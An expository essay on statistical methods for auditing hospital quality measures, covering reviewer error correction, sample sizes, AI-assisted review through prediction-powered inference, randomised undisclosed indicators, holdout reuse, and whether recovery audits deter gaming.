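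A 12% false-pass rate across all 3,600 recorded passes would mean 432 false passes. If the recorded failures are correct, 3,168 of the 4,000 cases actually passed, so compliance was about 79% (interval 74% to 83%), not 90%. If the reviewers are reliable, 150 charts are enough to reject the reported 90%, but not to estimate the true figure precisely. Reading 600 charts would roughly halve the interval's width, giving a range of about 10% to 15% for false passes. CMS's *Medicare Program Integrity Manual* (2023) does not set a single minimum sample size for all situations, which seems right, since the precision needed depends on how the result will be used.

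### When the reviewers are wrong

Reviewers can miss false passes and reject genuine ones. Call the share of false passes they catch their sensitivity, and the share of genuine passes they uphold their specificity. The Rogan-Gladen formula, which dates from 1978, uses both to correct the observed rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If reviewers have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity and reject 12% of passes, the estimated share that are actually false is 0.07/0.85, or about 8%. For example, if 82 of 1,000 passes are false, the reviewers catch 74 of them and wrongly reject 46 of the 918 genuine ones, for a total of 120 rejections, or 12%. More than a third of those rejections are the reviewers' mistakes. Correcting for reviewer error raises the group's estimated compliance from 79% to about 83%.

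The auditor can estimate the two rates by slipping charts with known answers into the reviewers' pile, either planted charts or real ones that a senior panel has settled. An example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this calibration matters. On a rapid test, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The test's specificity had been estimated from only 32 people without HIV. The correction lowered the figure to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with anything from zero to more than the original figure.

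The hypothetical audit has the same weakness. The corrected 8% would have a standard error of 3.1 points if the auditor knew both rates exactly, but 4.6 points if each rate were estimated from 50 charts. In the second case, the 95% interval reaches zero, so the reviewers' mistakes could explain every false pass they reported. Nearly all of the extra uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity. Raising the number of known genuine passes from 50 to 500 would lower the standard error to 3.3 points, while adding known false passes would barely help. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which applies the formula to AI reviewers, also proposes adjusting the mix of calibration cases to narrow the interval.

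These intervals are rough. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* warns that the interval Rogan and Gladen proposed performs poorly. The formula can also give a negative number of false passes, which at 95% specificity happens whenever the observed rate is below 5%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one film catalogue were negative because specificity was estimated from three labels.

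A new AI tool can make the calibration out of date. Suppose an AI scribe starts writing more convincing notes, so that reviewers catch only 50% of the false passes instead of 90%. An observed rate of 12% would then correspond to a true rate of about 16%, but an auditor still using last year's sensitivity would report 8%. The calibration charts should come from the same tool as the audited charts, and preferably from the same months.

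### Has anything changed?

Suppose reviewers would uphold 90% of passes from the year before the AI tool and 85% from the year after. To detect the difference with two separate samples, the auditor needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

charts from each year. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The answer is about 680 charts a year, or nearly 1,400 in all. The number rises steeply as the difference shrinks:

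| Share upheld, before and after | Charts needed from each year |
|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | About 200 |
| 90% and 85% | About 680 |
| 90% and 88% | About 3,840 |

The last row requires more charts than the group has passes. An auditor who reads 150 charts a year has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%, so a finding of "no significant change" from such an audit is poor evidence that nothing changed.

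Reported scores are also noisy because they come from small samples. The four teaching hospitals in *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* reviewed up to 20 sepsis charts a month for the measure. A hospital that scores 90% on 240 charts a year has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points, even without any gaming.

Correcting for reviewers' mistakes adds more uncertainty to a comparison between years, because each year's correction is uncertain. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a study of language-model evaluation, correction reduced the difference between two test conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

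Checking the same cases twice can require far fewer charts. An auditor can do this to compare the old and new versions of a scoring tool, but not to compare patients' treatment before and after a new system. Most charts get the same verdict from both versions, and the difference in pass rates depends only on those that change. Suppose 7% of charts go from fail to pass under the new version and 2% go from pass to fail, a net gain of five points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a paired formula by which about 275 charts would be enough for 80% power. Pairing helps because it removes the differences between patients. If the two versions' verdicts were unrelated, pairing would not help, and the auditor would again need about 680 charts.

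### Charts that resemble each other

The calculations so far treat every chart as a separate piece of evidence. But a doctor who never rechecks circulation may produce ten false passes for one reason. If an auditor picks 15 doctors at random and reads ten charts from each, the 150 charts contain less information than 150 drawn from the whole list. The *design effect* measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

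Here m is the number of charts per doctor and ρ is the correlation between charts from the same doctor. With ten charts per doctor and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 150 charts give about as much precision as 79 independent charts. The interval around 12% widens from 8–18% to roughly 7–21%.

A simple random draw from the full list avoids this loss if the auditor only wants the error rate for that year's cases. According to CMS's manual, Medicare claims from the same place or provider may resemble each other, but this doesn't make the draw any less random. The resemblance does matter if the auditor wants to generalise to next year or to the AI tool. Boussina and colleagues allowed for it in the San Diego trial by including each physician in the statistical model.

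Auditors can account for clustering and reviewer error together by resampling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, redrew its 82 papers with replacement 10,000 times, along with its AI classifier's sensitivity and specificity, and recalculated the corrected rate each time. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. A hospital auditor could redraw doctors instead of papers.

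Software updates are an extreme case of clustering. An update that reaches every doctor on the same morning is a single event, however many charts it affects. Reading 5,000 charts from before and after would measure the change very precisely, but it couldn't separate the update's effect from that of a new triage policy that began the same week. Staggering the rollout would help much more than reading additional charts.

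### Putting the effort where the errors are

Stratification can make a small audit more informative. Suppose 1,200 of the 3,600 passes depend on a sentence that the AI scribe drafted, and 30% of those are false. The other 2,400 have stronger evidence, and 3% of them are false. The overall rate is again 12%.

A simple random sample of 150 would contain about 50 AI-drafted passes. The estimate is most precise when the number of charts drawn from each group is proportional to the group's size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), which measures how much its verdicts vary. Drawing 86 charts from the AI-drafted group and 64 from the other on this basis gives an estimate as precise as one from a simple random sample of about 220 charts.

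As in the 370-chart audit, the auditor must weight the two results by the size of the groups. Pooling the 150 charts without weighting would give a false-pass rate of 18%. The auditor also has to guess the error rates before reading any charts, and last year's audit is the obvious source for the guess. A bad guess wastes some charts but doesn't bias a properly weighted result.

### Looking before the audit is finished

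An auditor who reads charts in quarterly batches will want to look at the results each quarter. If they test for a change each time at the usual 5% level and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm over four tests rises to about 13%. Conversely, a hospital that ends an audit early after a good quarter can miss a real problem.

An auditor who plans four equally spaced looks at the data can keep the overall false-alarm rate at about 5% by testing at the 1.8% level each time. To look after every chart, the auditor can instead use *confidence sequences*, which are intervals that stay valid however often anyone checks them and whenever the audit stops.

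Being free to check results and stop an audit at any time requires more human labels. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that combines a confidence sequence with AI verdicts and sends people the cases where human labels are hardest to predict. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval ten points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. An ordinary 95% interval of that width never needs more than about 385 labels, even without AI, if the auditor commits to the number in advance. For most hospitals, a few planned looks at the data are the better choice.

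### Letting an AI read every chart

A language model could read all 3,600 passes in an afternoon. Its error rate would be unknown, so its count alone proves little. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), uses a random human-reviewed subset to correct the model's average. The basic formula has a longer history in survey sampling, where statisticians call it the difference estimator:

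estimate = average AI verdict on all charts + average of (human verdict − AI verdict) on the human-read charts

Suppose the AI rejects 324 of the 3,600 passes (9%) as false. Human reviewers read a random 150 of the 3,600 charts and reject 18. The AI had rejected 14 of the same 150, including 12 of those 18. Its count for the sample was 4 too low, or 2.7 percentage points, so the estimated false-pass rate is 9% + 2.7%, or 11.7%.

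This is close to the 12% that the humans found on their own, but the interval is narrower, at about 8% to 15%. Without the AI, people would have needed to read about 280 charts for the same precision. The interval is narrower because the uncertainty in the correction depends only on how often the AI and the humans disagree, and here they disagreed on eight charts out of 150.

The correction works even if the AI is badly biased, as long as the human sample is random and nobody has tuned the AI on those charts. If a developer adjusts the prompt until the AI matches the 150 human verdicts, the measured correction will be too small for the other 3,450.

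Chen and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for the saving. In a refined version called PPI++, which gives the AI less weight when it is less informative, the number of human readings falls by roughly R², the squared correlation between the AI's verdicts and the humans'. For an AI that catches 90% of false passes and upholds 95% of genuine ones, their formulas give these savings:

| True share of false passes | Human readings saved |
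|---|---|
| 2% | 23% |
| 5% | 41% |
| 12% | 59% |
| 30% | 72% |

The same AI is much less useful in a clean hospital, because most of the passes it rejects there are genuine. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how much human work an AI saves, since an AI that never rejected anything would be correct on 88% of the group's passes but save no work.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a similar case outside health care. An AI judge flagged no defects in a batch of automated customer transactions, while human reviewers confirmed 23. The Rogan-Gladen formula cannot correct such a result because there are no flags to scale up. Prediction-powered inference would rely on the human sample alone.

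Using the AI can make the results of a very small audit slightly worse. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI-scribe company Abridge and two universities, show that this happens because PPI++ has to estimate the AI's usefulness from the same few human labels. For bell-shaped data, the method helps only if the correlation between the AI's labels and the human labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human-labeled charts. That threshold is 0.24 for 20 charts and 0.08 for 150, so the problem mostly disappears at the sizes discussed here. They also found that using the same labels to set the AI's weight and to estimate the metric tends to make the interval too narrow. To correct this, they split the labels in half, use each half to set the AI's weight for the other, and average the two results.

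### Why the AI reviewer needs different blind spots

Suppose the AI reviewer runs on the same model as the hospital's scoring tool and accepts most of the same bad evidence. It catches 20% of the false passes and upholds 99% of the genuine ones. An audit using only the AI reviewer would estimate a false-pass rate of 3% and put the group's compliance at 87%. Adding a random human sample would still correct the estimated false-pass rate to about 12%, but the AI would reduce the number of human readings needed by only 12%, instead of 59%.

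So shared errors waste effort. The greater danger is that they get into the human verdicts, because the method corrects the AI only to the human standard. In the recommender study, for instance, the human labellers' form showed the AI's verdict. If reviewers go along with a verdict they can see, the measured disagreement shrinks, the interval narrows and the result looks better than it is.

Hiding the AI's verdict from human reviewers keeps it from influencing them, but a false sentence in the chart can still mislead both them and the AI. When both make the same mistake, the correction is zero, and even reading every chart in the hospital would only make the wrong estimate more precise. This is another reason to give the human reviewers evidence from outside the chart. Gao and colleagues note that different language models often make highly correlated errors, so buying the AI reviewer from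 another vendor is not enough on its own.

### From a sample to a bill

Under CMS's ordinary rules for auditing providers' claims, contractors may extrapolate from a sample when they find a sustained or high level of payment error, or when documented education has failed to correct it, according to a later revision of CMS's manual. (The litigation over private insurers' diagnoses concerns a separate programme.)

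Extrapolating from a sample can greatly increase the overpayment total. In an appeal published by HHS, the US health department, a contractor found $5,850.72 of overpayments in its sample and extrapolated them to $398,737.

Because a sample can overstate the error rate by chance, CMS normally demands less than the best estimate of the overpayment. Under its manual, contractors should use the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval, which is expected to fall below the true overpayment in about nine audits out of ten. If that limit exceeds the total Medicare paid for the cases in the frame, the demand is capped at that total. The contractor in the appeal used the lower limit of a two-sided 90% interval, which is more favorable to the provider because it is expected to fall below the true overpayment in about 19 audits out of 20.

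Suppose a private insurer pays the hypothetical group $500 for each recorded pass. The 18 false passes in the sample cost the insurer $9,000. Extrapolation gives the following figures:

| Basis for the demand | False passes | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, 12% | 432 | $216,000 |
| Lower limit from 150 charts, 9.0% | 324 | $162,000 |
| Lower limit if 600 charts also showed 12%, 10.4% | About 374 | $187,000 |
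| Lower limit from 150 charts, corrected for reviewer error, 4.7% | About 170 | $85,000 |

Using the lower limit protects the group from an unlucky sample and reduces the amount the auditor can demand when the sample is small. Reading another 450 charts would raise the demand by about $25,000, or $56 a chart, which may not cover the reviewers' time.

Reviewer error makes a bigger difference than sample size. In the last row, correcting for reviewer error cuts the demand almost in half, even when the 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity are treated as exact. A group facing a $162,000 bill therefore has good reason to ask how often the reviewers reject genuine passes, and an auditor who doesn't know shouldn't extrapolate.

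The auditor should also count errors that cost the group money. Under CMS's procedure, contractors look for underpayments as well as overpayments in each sampled case. If 40 of the group's 400 cases recorded as failures actually passed, as in the 370-chart audit, the insurer owes the group $20,000.

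## Rotating and undisclosed indicators

Even a large chart audit covers only the measures the auditor chose to check. If a hospital knows in January that the auditor will reread only SEP-1 cases, its managers and vendors can spend the year on SEP-1 and neglect other measures. The auditor can respond by withholding part of the plan. An *undisclosed indicator* is a measure whose use or exact definition the auditor keeps from those assessed until the period it covers has ended.

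There are four main designs:

| Design | What the hospital knows in advance | What it learns afterwards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from a public bank | All the candidate indicators and how the draw works | Which ones counted | A trick that raises many indicators still pays |
| Rotating schedule | That the set changes each year | This year's set | Easy to predict late in a cycle |
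| Hidden cut-off or time window | The indicator | The cut-off, or which weeks counted | Shifting every recorded time still pays |
| Wholly secret indicator | At most that one exists | Its definition | No guidance, and the secret wears off |

Rotation is the easiest design to run, but past audits can reveal which indicators come next. If the auditor uses each of 20 indicators once in five years, four a year, the hospital knows in the fifth year which four are left. Drawing four at random from all 20 each year prevents this, but each indicator then has about a one-in-three chance (0.8 to the fifth power) of going unchecked for five years.

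A hidden cut-off discourages hospitals from aiming just to meet the threshold. England's four-hour target gave an emergency department full credit for discharging a patient after 3 hours 55 minutes and none after 4 hours 5 minutes. If the government had instead waited until the year was over and then picked a limit at random between three and five hours, those ten minutes would have raised the chance of a pass by only about 8 percentage points (10 minutes out of 120). Saving ten minutes for a patient who had waited four and a half hours would have counted just as much. The government could have created the same incentive openly by giving partial credit for each minute saved between three and five hours. Neither method would prevent a tool from making waits look shorter by recording every arrival ten minutes late.

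Bevan and Hood illustrate the risk of publishing thresholds with the case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. Statistical monitoring of deaths, applied to the historical data, would have identified him in 1988. But they think he would probably have kept the number of deaths below the thresholds if he had known them.

A wholly secret indicator is the hardest to game, but Manheim (2020) warns in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that people who don't understand the goal will find the rewards arbitrary and won't be motivated by them. People can also infer the metric over time from who gets rewarded, so he recommends using a secret metric once and then changing it. Secret metrics are therefore better suited to detecting problems than to setting pay.

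### Public rules and a hidden draw

Bevan and Hood propose that performance targets should be "transparent in process and in retrospect but not in real time". Lottery players, for example, can inspect every rule without learning the winning numbers in advance. Similarly, drivers may know where speed cameras are without knowing whether a particular camera is on or what speed triggers it. This uncertainty matters more when targets are specific, because advance notice of an assessment against broad standards does little to help anyone who wants to game it.

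The hospital still needs proof that the auditor didn't look at the results first and then choose the indicators that made it look bad. A cryptographic hash can provide this. Before the year begins, the auditor publishes

c = H(chosen indicators ‖ r)

where H is a hash function, as in the untouched copy of the raw data, and r is a long random string that the auditor keeps secret. After the year ends, the auditor reveals the indicators and r, and anyone can recalculate c. If the auditor had switched even one indicator, the result would not match.

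The hash must include the random string r because there are only 4,845 ways to choose four indicators from 20. Without r, a vendor could hash every possible set in well under a second and see which one matched. The auditor should publish only one hash a year, in a place agreed beforehand, because an auditor who published fifty could later open the most convenient one. If the auditor never opens the hash, the hospital should get the benefit of the doubt.

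A matching hash proves when the auditor chose the indicators, but not that the choice was random or that nobody leaked it. To make the choice random, the auditor can publish the hash of a secret string in December and wait for the next national lottery result. The auditor then calculates H(secret string ‖ lottery result ‖ indicator number) for each indicator, sorts the results and selects the first four indicators. The auditor can't rig the selection because the string was fixed before the lottery result was known, and the hospital can't work out the selection without the string.

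Auditors can often calculate an indicator from stored records. In that case, it is easier to hold the draw after the year ends, using only a public lottery result, because the choice cannot leak before it is made. Only indicators that need someone on the ward, such as covert observation, require an earlier draw and secrecy.

### When unpredictability helps

Suppose a payer gives the hypothetical group $100,000 for each of four indicators that meets its standard. Gaming an indicator costs $30,000, and improving it honestly, through work that helps only that indicator, costs $50,000. If the payer announces the four indicators, the group can make a $280,000 profit by gaming all of them.

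If the payer draws the four indicators from a public bank of 20, gaming one indicator pays off with probability 0.2, so it brings in $20,000 on average, which is less than it costs. Honest work on a single indicator has the same chance of paying off and loses even more money, so the draw discourages both.

The draw helps only if real improvement raises many indicators at once. Suppose faster triage costs $150,000 and brings ten of the 20 indicators up to standard. On average, two of those ten will be among the four drawn, so the group earns $200,000, a profit of $50,000, and faster triage is now the only one of the three options worth paying for.

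AI can undo this advantage, because one software change can be used to game many indicators at once. If a new scribe template costs $30,000 and improves the wording behind ten indicators, it too brings in $200,000 on average. Manheim similarly notes that testing more subjects in schools does nothing to stop pupils who cheat on every test. Twenty indicators that all depend on the scribe's text offer little more protection than one, so a useful bank mixes indicators from different sources, such as pump logs, other hospitals' claims and patient surveys, so that no single change to the notes affects many of them.

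Unpredictability can also backfire when the stakes are too low. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, gives the example of police who can patrol only a few roads. If they don't reveal which roads, drivers may slow down everywhere. But if the chance of a fine is too small to worry drivers, they won't slow down at all, and the police would do better to announce the patrols so that people drive safely on at least those roads. For the same reason, Lazear concludes that schools should announce exactly what a test will cover when pupils find learning difficult, and keep the standard vaguer for more able pupils.

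In the payer's scheme, each indicator is worth $20,000 to the group under a surprise draw, while each announced indicator is worth $100,000. If the group could not game the indicators and each honest improvement cost $15,000, it would improve all 20 under the draw but only the four announced ones if the payer published the list. At $50,000 each, it would improve none under the draw and would still improve the four announced ones. A struggling hospital that finds every improvement expensive may therefore need a published list more than a well-run hospital does.

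Auditors with small budgets can also concentrate their checks. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) show in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that intermittent periods of especially heavy surveillance can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime. A hospital auditor might likewise put a whole quarter's effort into one randomly chosen department, instead of checking every department too lightly to have an effect.

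### The price of uncertainty

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, add that hospitals usually know better than the payer which indicators are easy to raise. In their model an agent divides effort between two tasks, one of which is cheaper for that agent, and only the agent knows which. The payer wants both done. The agent's cost is

½(e₁ + λe₂)²

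where e₁ is effort on the cheaper task, e₂ is effort on the other, and λ, which is at least 1, measures how much harder the second task is.

If λ is above 1, a payer that publishes a formula with a fixed rate for each task can't get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks, even by offering a choice of such formulas. At least one kind always concentrates on the task it finds easier. The payer can instead write two formulas, each favouring a different task, and toss a coin to decide which applies. In the simplest version, the chosen task pays $100 an hour and the other pays nothing. Ten hours on one task earn either $1,000 or nothing, while five hours on each earn $500 for certain, so an agent who dislikes risk will move towards an even split.

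The payer has to compensate the agent for the risk that remains, and sometimes this costs more than the gaming did. According to Ederer and colleagues, a published formula is better if any of the following holds:

- The payer already knows which task the agent finds easier.
- The agent is not risk-averse enough for the coin toss to make it work on both tasks.
- The payer's wish for balance is weaker than the agent's preference for the easier task.

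The coin toss works better when the payer cares a lot about balance and the agent only slightly prefers one task, or when the agent strongly dislikes risk and measurement is precise. These results compare simple formulas. A sufficiently complicated published contract could in principle match or outperform the coin toss, but it would be hard to write and hard for the agent to understand.

Randomly selecting indicators encourages balanced effort only if the agent is risk-averse, and a software tool tuned to get the highest average score is not. Drawing four indicators out of 20 gives the same average score as counting all 20 at a fifth of the weight, so the tool will raise whichever indicators are easiest to raise. Ederer and colleagues did not model software, but if this reasoning is right, any balance has to come from the managers who choose and tune the tool. A large hospital group with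 many sources of income may not be very risk-averse either.

Drawing four of the 20 indicators makes sense because it reduces the number of charts the auditor must check. At 150 charts per indicator, auditing four takes 600 charts, while auditing all 20 would take 3,000. If checking took no effort, the auditor should count all 20, which would reward the same work with less luck involved.

The theory also conflicts with the case for committing in advance. In an earlier version of their article, Ederer and colleagues found that a payer who picks the formula after seeing the results does at least as well as one who picks it at random, because an agent who neglects a task makes that task more likely to count. Few hospitals would trust a payer with that power. Manheim warns that choosing a metric afterwards can look unfair and invite corruption, and suggests fixing the method of randomisation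 in advance. Fixing the method seems worth the small loss of deterrence.

### Thin evidence from health care

Hospitals already face unannounced inspections by the Joint Commission. The best evidence that announcing when performance will be measured distorts care is the brief jump in English emergency departments' performance during their announced target week. The jump is much weaker evidence that hospitals would have done better all year if they hadn't known which week would be measured.

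The case for undisclosed indicators rests mostly on theory. Bevan and Hood proposed randomness because they had seen published targets fail, but they did not test it, and the results of Ederer and colleagues come from equations and numerical examples. A large group of clinics could test the idea by telling a random half of its clinics which four indicators will count. If the informed clinics improve on those four and the others don't, the announcement caused the difference. Data from outside the clinics could help show whether patient care improved or only its documentation did.

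### Objections

A changing set of indicators makes trends hard to follow. The simplest remedy is to keep publishing the hospital's own figures for all 20 indicators every year, mark the four that the auditor checked, and have the auditor include one or two important ones, such as SEP-1, in every audit. Measures that rely on covert observation will still have gaps, because auditors can't observe care that has already happened.

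Luck is a more serious objection. A hospital that meets the standard on ten of the 20 indicators has about a 4% chance of meeting it on all four indicators drawn, and the same chance of meeting it on none. Of two equally good hospitals, one could therefore receive $400,000 and the other nothing. Drawing the same indicators for every hospital wouldn't remove the effect of luck, since hospitals will be good at different things. Averaging over three years, drawing eight indicators or paying less for each indicator would reduce it.

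The US Social Security Act requires Medicare to announce the performance standards for its hospital value-based purchasing programme at least 60 days before the performance period begins, so that programme cannot use a hidden cut-off. The Texas ruling on Medicare's diagnosis audits, which was based on inadequate public notice, also suggests that undisclosed rules are legally risky. A private group has more freedom to include a hidden draw of indicators in its contracts with hospitals and vendors. Drawing from a public bank of indicators should be easier to defend than using a secret one, because the hospital has been told everything except which indicators were drawn.

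Clinicians need to know what good care is, and an auditor who hides that does harm. The auditor should therefore take every indicator, even a secret one, from guidance that clinicians already have, and hide only which indicators will count. For example, clinicians already know that septic patients need early antibiotics, so the auditor can withhold whether this year's audit checks for early treatment.

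Undisclosed indicators can also leak. Manheim points out that the managers who run a scheme may be judged on its results, which gives them a reason to hint at what is being measured. AI models are a newer source of leaks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models, the raw models from which developers build products, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for these leaked examples, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. If an auditor saves a secret indicator in a shared folder or pastes it into a chatbot, a vendor's model may eventually learn it.

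### How results teach the optimiser

Published results can reveal which indicators an auditor uses, even if no one leaks the list. Suppose the auditor secretly chooses four of 20 indicators, uses the same four every year, and publishes only each hospital's average across them. A vendor that knows all 20 figures for one hospital can calculate the average for each of the 4,845 possible sets of four and discard those that don't match the published average. If the 20 figures have a standard deviation of ten points and the auditor reports the average to a tenth of a point, roughly 30 sets will remain. Repeating the check with a second hospital's figures will usually leave only the correct set.

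Reusing the same charts causes a different leak. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated it in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), using made-up data in which every label was a coin flip, so no method could truly predict more than 50% of them. They had 10,000 records for building a classifier and another 10,000, the holdout, for testing it, each with 10,000 attributes. An imaginary analyst kept 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, combined them and tested the result on the same holdout, which gave a measured accuracy of over 63%.

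The same could happen to a hospital auditor who tests every new version of a scribe on the same 1,000 charts. Even without seeing the charts, a vendor that tries thousands of small wording changes and keeps those that score slightly better will eventually report an improvement that exists only on those charts.

Dwork and colleagues designed a method called Thresholdout to limit this. Applied to an audit, it would work as follows:

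1. The vendor measures its tool on its own charts.
2. The auditor measures the tool on the hidden charts and compares the two figures.
3. If they differ by less than a threshold, which was about four percentage points in the experiment, the auditor just repeats the vendor's figure.
4. If they differ by more, the auditor gives the hidden figure with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
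5. When the budget runs out, the auditor stops answering.

The auditor also adds noise to the threshold, so the vendor can't locate it exactly. In the coin-flip experiment, the method prevented the false gain. It allows a very large number of questions, as long as few of them reveal a real discrepancy.

Short answers limit how much a vendor can learn about the hidden charts. If the chance that a fixed tool looks much better on those charts than it really is is at most β, then after k yes-or-no answers the chance is at most 2ᵏ × β, because the vendor could have received 2ᵏ different sets of answers and built a different tool for each. With 1,000 charts, the chance that a fixed tool looks at least five points too good is at most 0.7%. Seven answers raise this limit to 86%, and after eight it exceeds 100% and provides no guarantee. For an error of ten points, the limit is still only about 0.2%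 after 20 answers. An exact score can take 1,001 values, so publishing one reveals more than eight yes-or-no answers do. These limits describe the worst case, and a vendor that isn't trying to exploit the charts will usually learn much less.

Detailed feedback is riskier than a single score. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four sets of language-model tests, using between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions. The attacker ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials when the feedback covered each task separately, and in 49% when it covered only the overall score. A report that breaks a hospital's result down by department, shift and type of error is more useful than a single score, both to doctors and to anyone tuning a tool to the audit.

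Ordinary use has done less damage than these attacks. Allouah and Duchi cite an analysis of more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a machine-learning website, which found little evidence of severe overfitting. But many results can build up without anyone planning an attack. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024 developers had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks of the ARC Prize, an AI reasoning competition, and that its organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

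A hospital that gets one result a year learns slowly, but a vendor with 300 hospital customers could get 300 results a year. The auditor should therefore count the results it releases by vendor rather than by hospital. Drawing new charts each year makes the vendor's knowledge of the old charts useless, but the vendor can still use what it has learned about the indicators. The test charts for new software versions are the hardest to replace because people have to write or review each one. For those charts, the auditor should report only "pass" or "fail" and limit the number of attempts.

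## Whether audits deter gaming

The extrapolated bill in the hypothetical group's audit came to $162,000. If the prospect of such a bill stops hospitals from gaming, the audit is worth much more than the money it recovers. Economists usually start from the model in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), which assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money.

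For a hospital that cares only about its average profit, gaming a quality measure stops paying when

q × s × F > g

where g is the gain from one false pass, q is the share of cases the auditor reads, s is the share of false passes that reviewers recognise, and F is what the hospital loses for each one they find. If the auditor reads 2% of cases and reviewers recognise 80% of the false ones, the chance of catching any particular false pass is 1.6%. The loss then has to exceed 62.5 times the gain. At $500 a pass, that is $31,250. In the version of the model that FindLaw sets out, a caught offender also loses the gain, so the penalty on top of repayment has to exceed 61.5 times the gain.

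Penalties this large would hurt honest hospitals whenever reviewers make mistakes. Suppose all 3,600 of the group's passes are genuine, but reviewers wrongly reject 5% of the genuine passes they check. They would reject three or four of the 72 charts they read, and the group would owe about $112,500 in an average year. Mistakes also weaken the deterrent, because genuine passes now risk rejection too. Gaming adds only 0.02 × (0.80 − 0.05), or 1.5 percentage points, to that risk, so the loss for each rejected pass has to rise to about 67 times the gain.

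In the formula, doubling the number of charts audited has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Becker says that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of conviction matters more than the severity of the punishment, though he found no prominent theory that explained this. If the same is true of hospitals, payers should prefer auditing more charts and imposing smaller penalties. Smaller penalties would also reduce the cost of each mistaken rejection.

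Extrapolation lets a small sample deter gaming without such extreme penalties. When the auditor reads 2% of cases, each false pass found in the sample counts as 50, so the hospital repays $25,000 for it instead of $500. On average, the hospital repays 80% of what it gained (0.02 × 0.8 × 50). To remove the profit from gaming, the payer then has to demand only 1.25 times the extrapolated amount.

Repayment alone is still not enough to deter gaming. Suppose the group has 432 false passes, worth $216,000. On average, it repays about $3,500 without extrapolation and about $173,000 with it. Even if reviewers caught every false pass they examined, the group would on average repay only what it had gained, so it would risk nothing beyond legal fees and embarrassment. If the payer audits only one hospital in four each year, it has to demand five times the extrapolated amount from those it audits to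 cancel the average gain from gaming.

### Medicare's recovery audits

Some of the strongest evidence of deterrence in health care comes from a Medicare programme that, by this arithmetic, should have deterred hardly anyone. Medicare pays hospitals a fixed amount for most admissions, however long the patient stays, which makes short stays profitable. In 2011 it began to let private firms reclaim payments for unnecessary admissions. An algorithm flagged suspicious claims, then a nurse or coder reviewed the records. In 2011, 37% of these reviews found an overpayment. The hospital had to return the money but owed no further penalty, and the firm kept 9% to 12.5% of what it recovered. At the programme's peak, the firms audited 4% of admissions.

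The audit firms chose hospitals they suspected, so simply comparing heavily and lightly audited hospitals would be misleading. But each of the four firms had its own region, and some audited much more than others. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) therefore compared hospitals with neighbours up to 100 miles away across a regional border. One Oklahoma hospital, for example, had an audit rate of 1.44%, while its neighbours in Kansas averaged 5.42%. To remove the effect of a hospital's own reputation, Shi predicted its audit rate from the rates of other hospitals in the same state.

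Before 2011, admissions on both sides of the borders followed similar trends. Each extra percentage point in a hospital's 2011 audit rate then reduced its admissions by 1.1% that year and by 1.9% in each of the next two. Most of the drop was in stays of two days or less. The drop lasted after Medicare scaled back the audits in 2014, unlike the brief drop in deaths during accreditation inspections. The average effect over all five years, 1.5%, was not statistically significant.

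Medicare saved $24 to $29 for every dollar it spent on the audits. The lower figure assumes that Medicare gave back 68% of the reclaimed money under a later settlement with hospitals. In that case, 89% of the savings came from admissions that the audits deterred. The higher figure assumes that Medicare kept all the money, which lowers the share from deterred admissions to 72%.

Hospitals spent between $178 and $218 on administration for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Most of this spending came all at once in 2011, which suggests that it went to investment rather than continuing paperwork. Hospitals with more audits were also more likely to install software that checks, while the patient is still in the emergency department, whether an admission meets the insurer's rules.

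Deterrence made the audits' costs worthwhile. Shi (2024), in *MVPF Appendix*, estimates that by 2013 the audits had cost hospitals and patients about $1.50 for each dollar returned to the government, compared with $8.05 if they had only recovered past payments.

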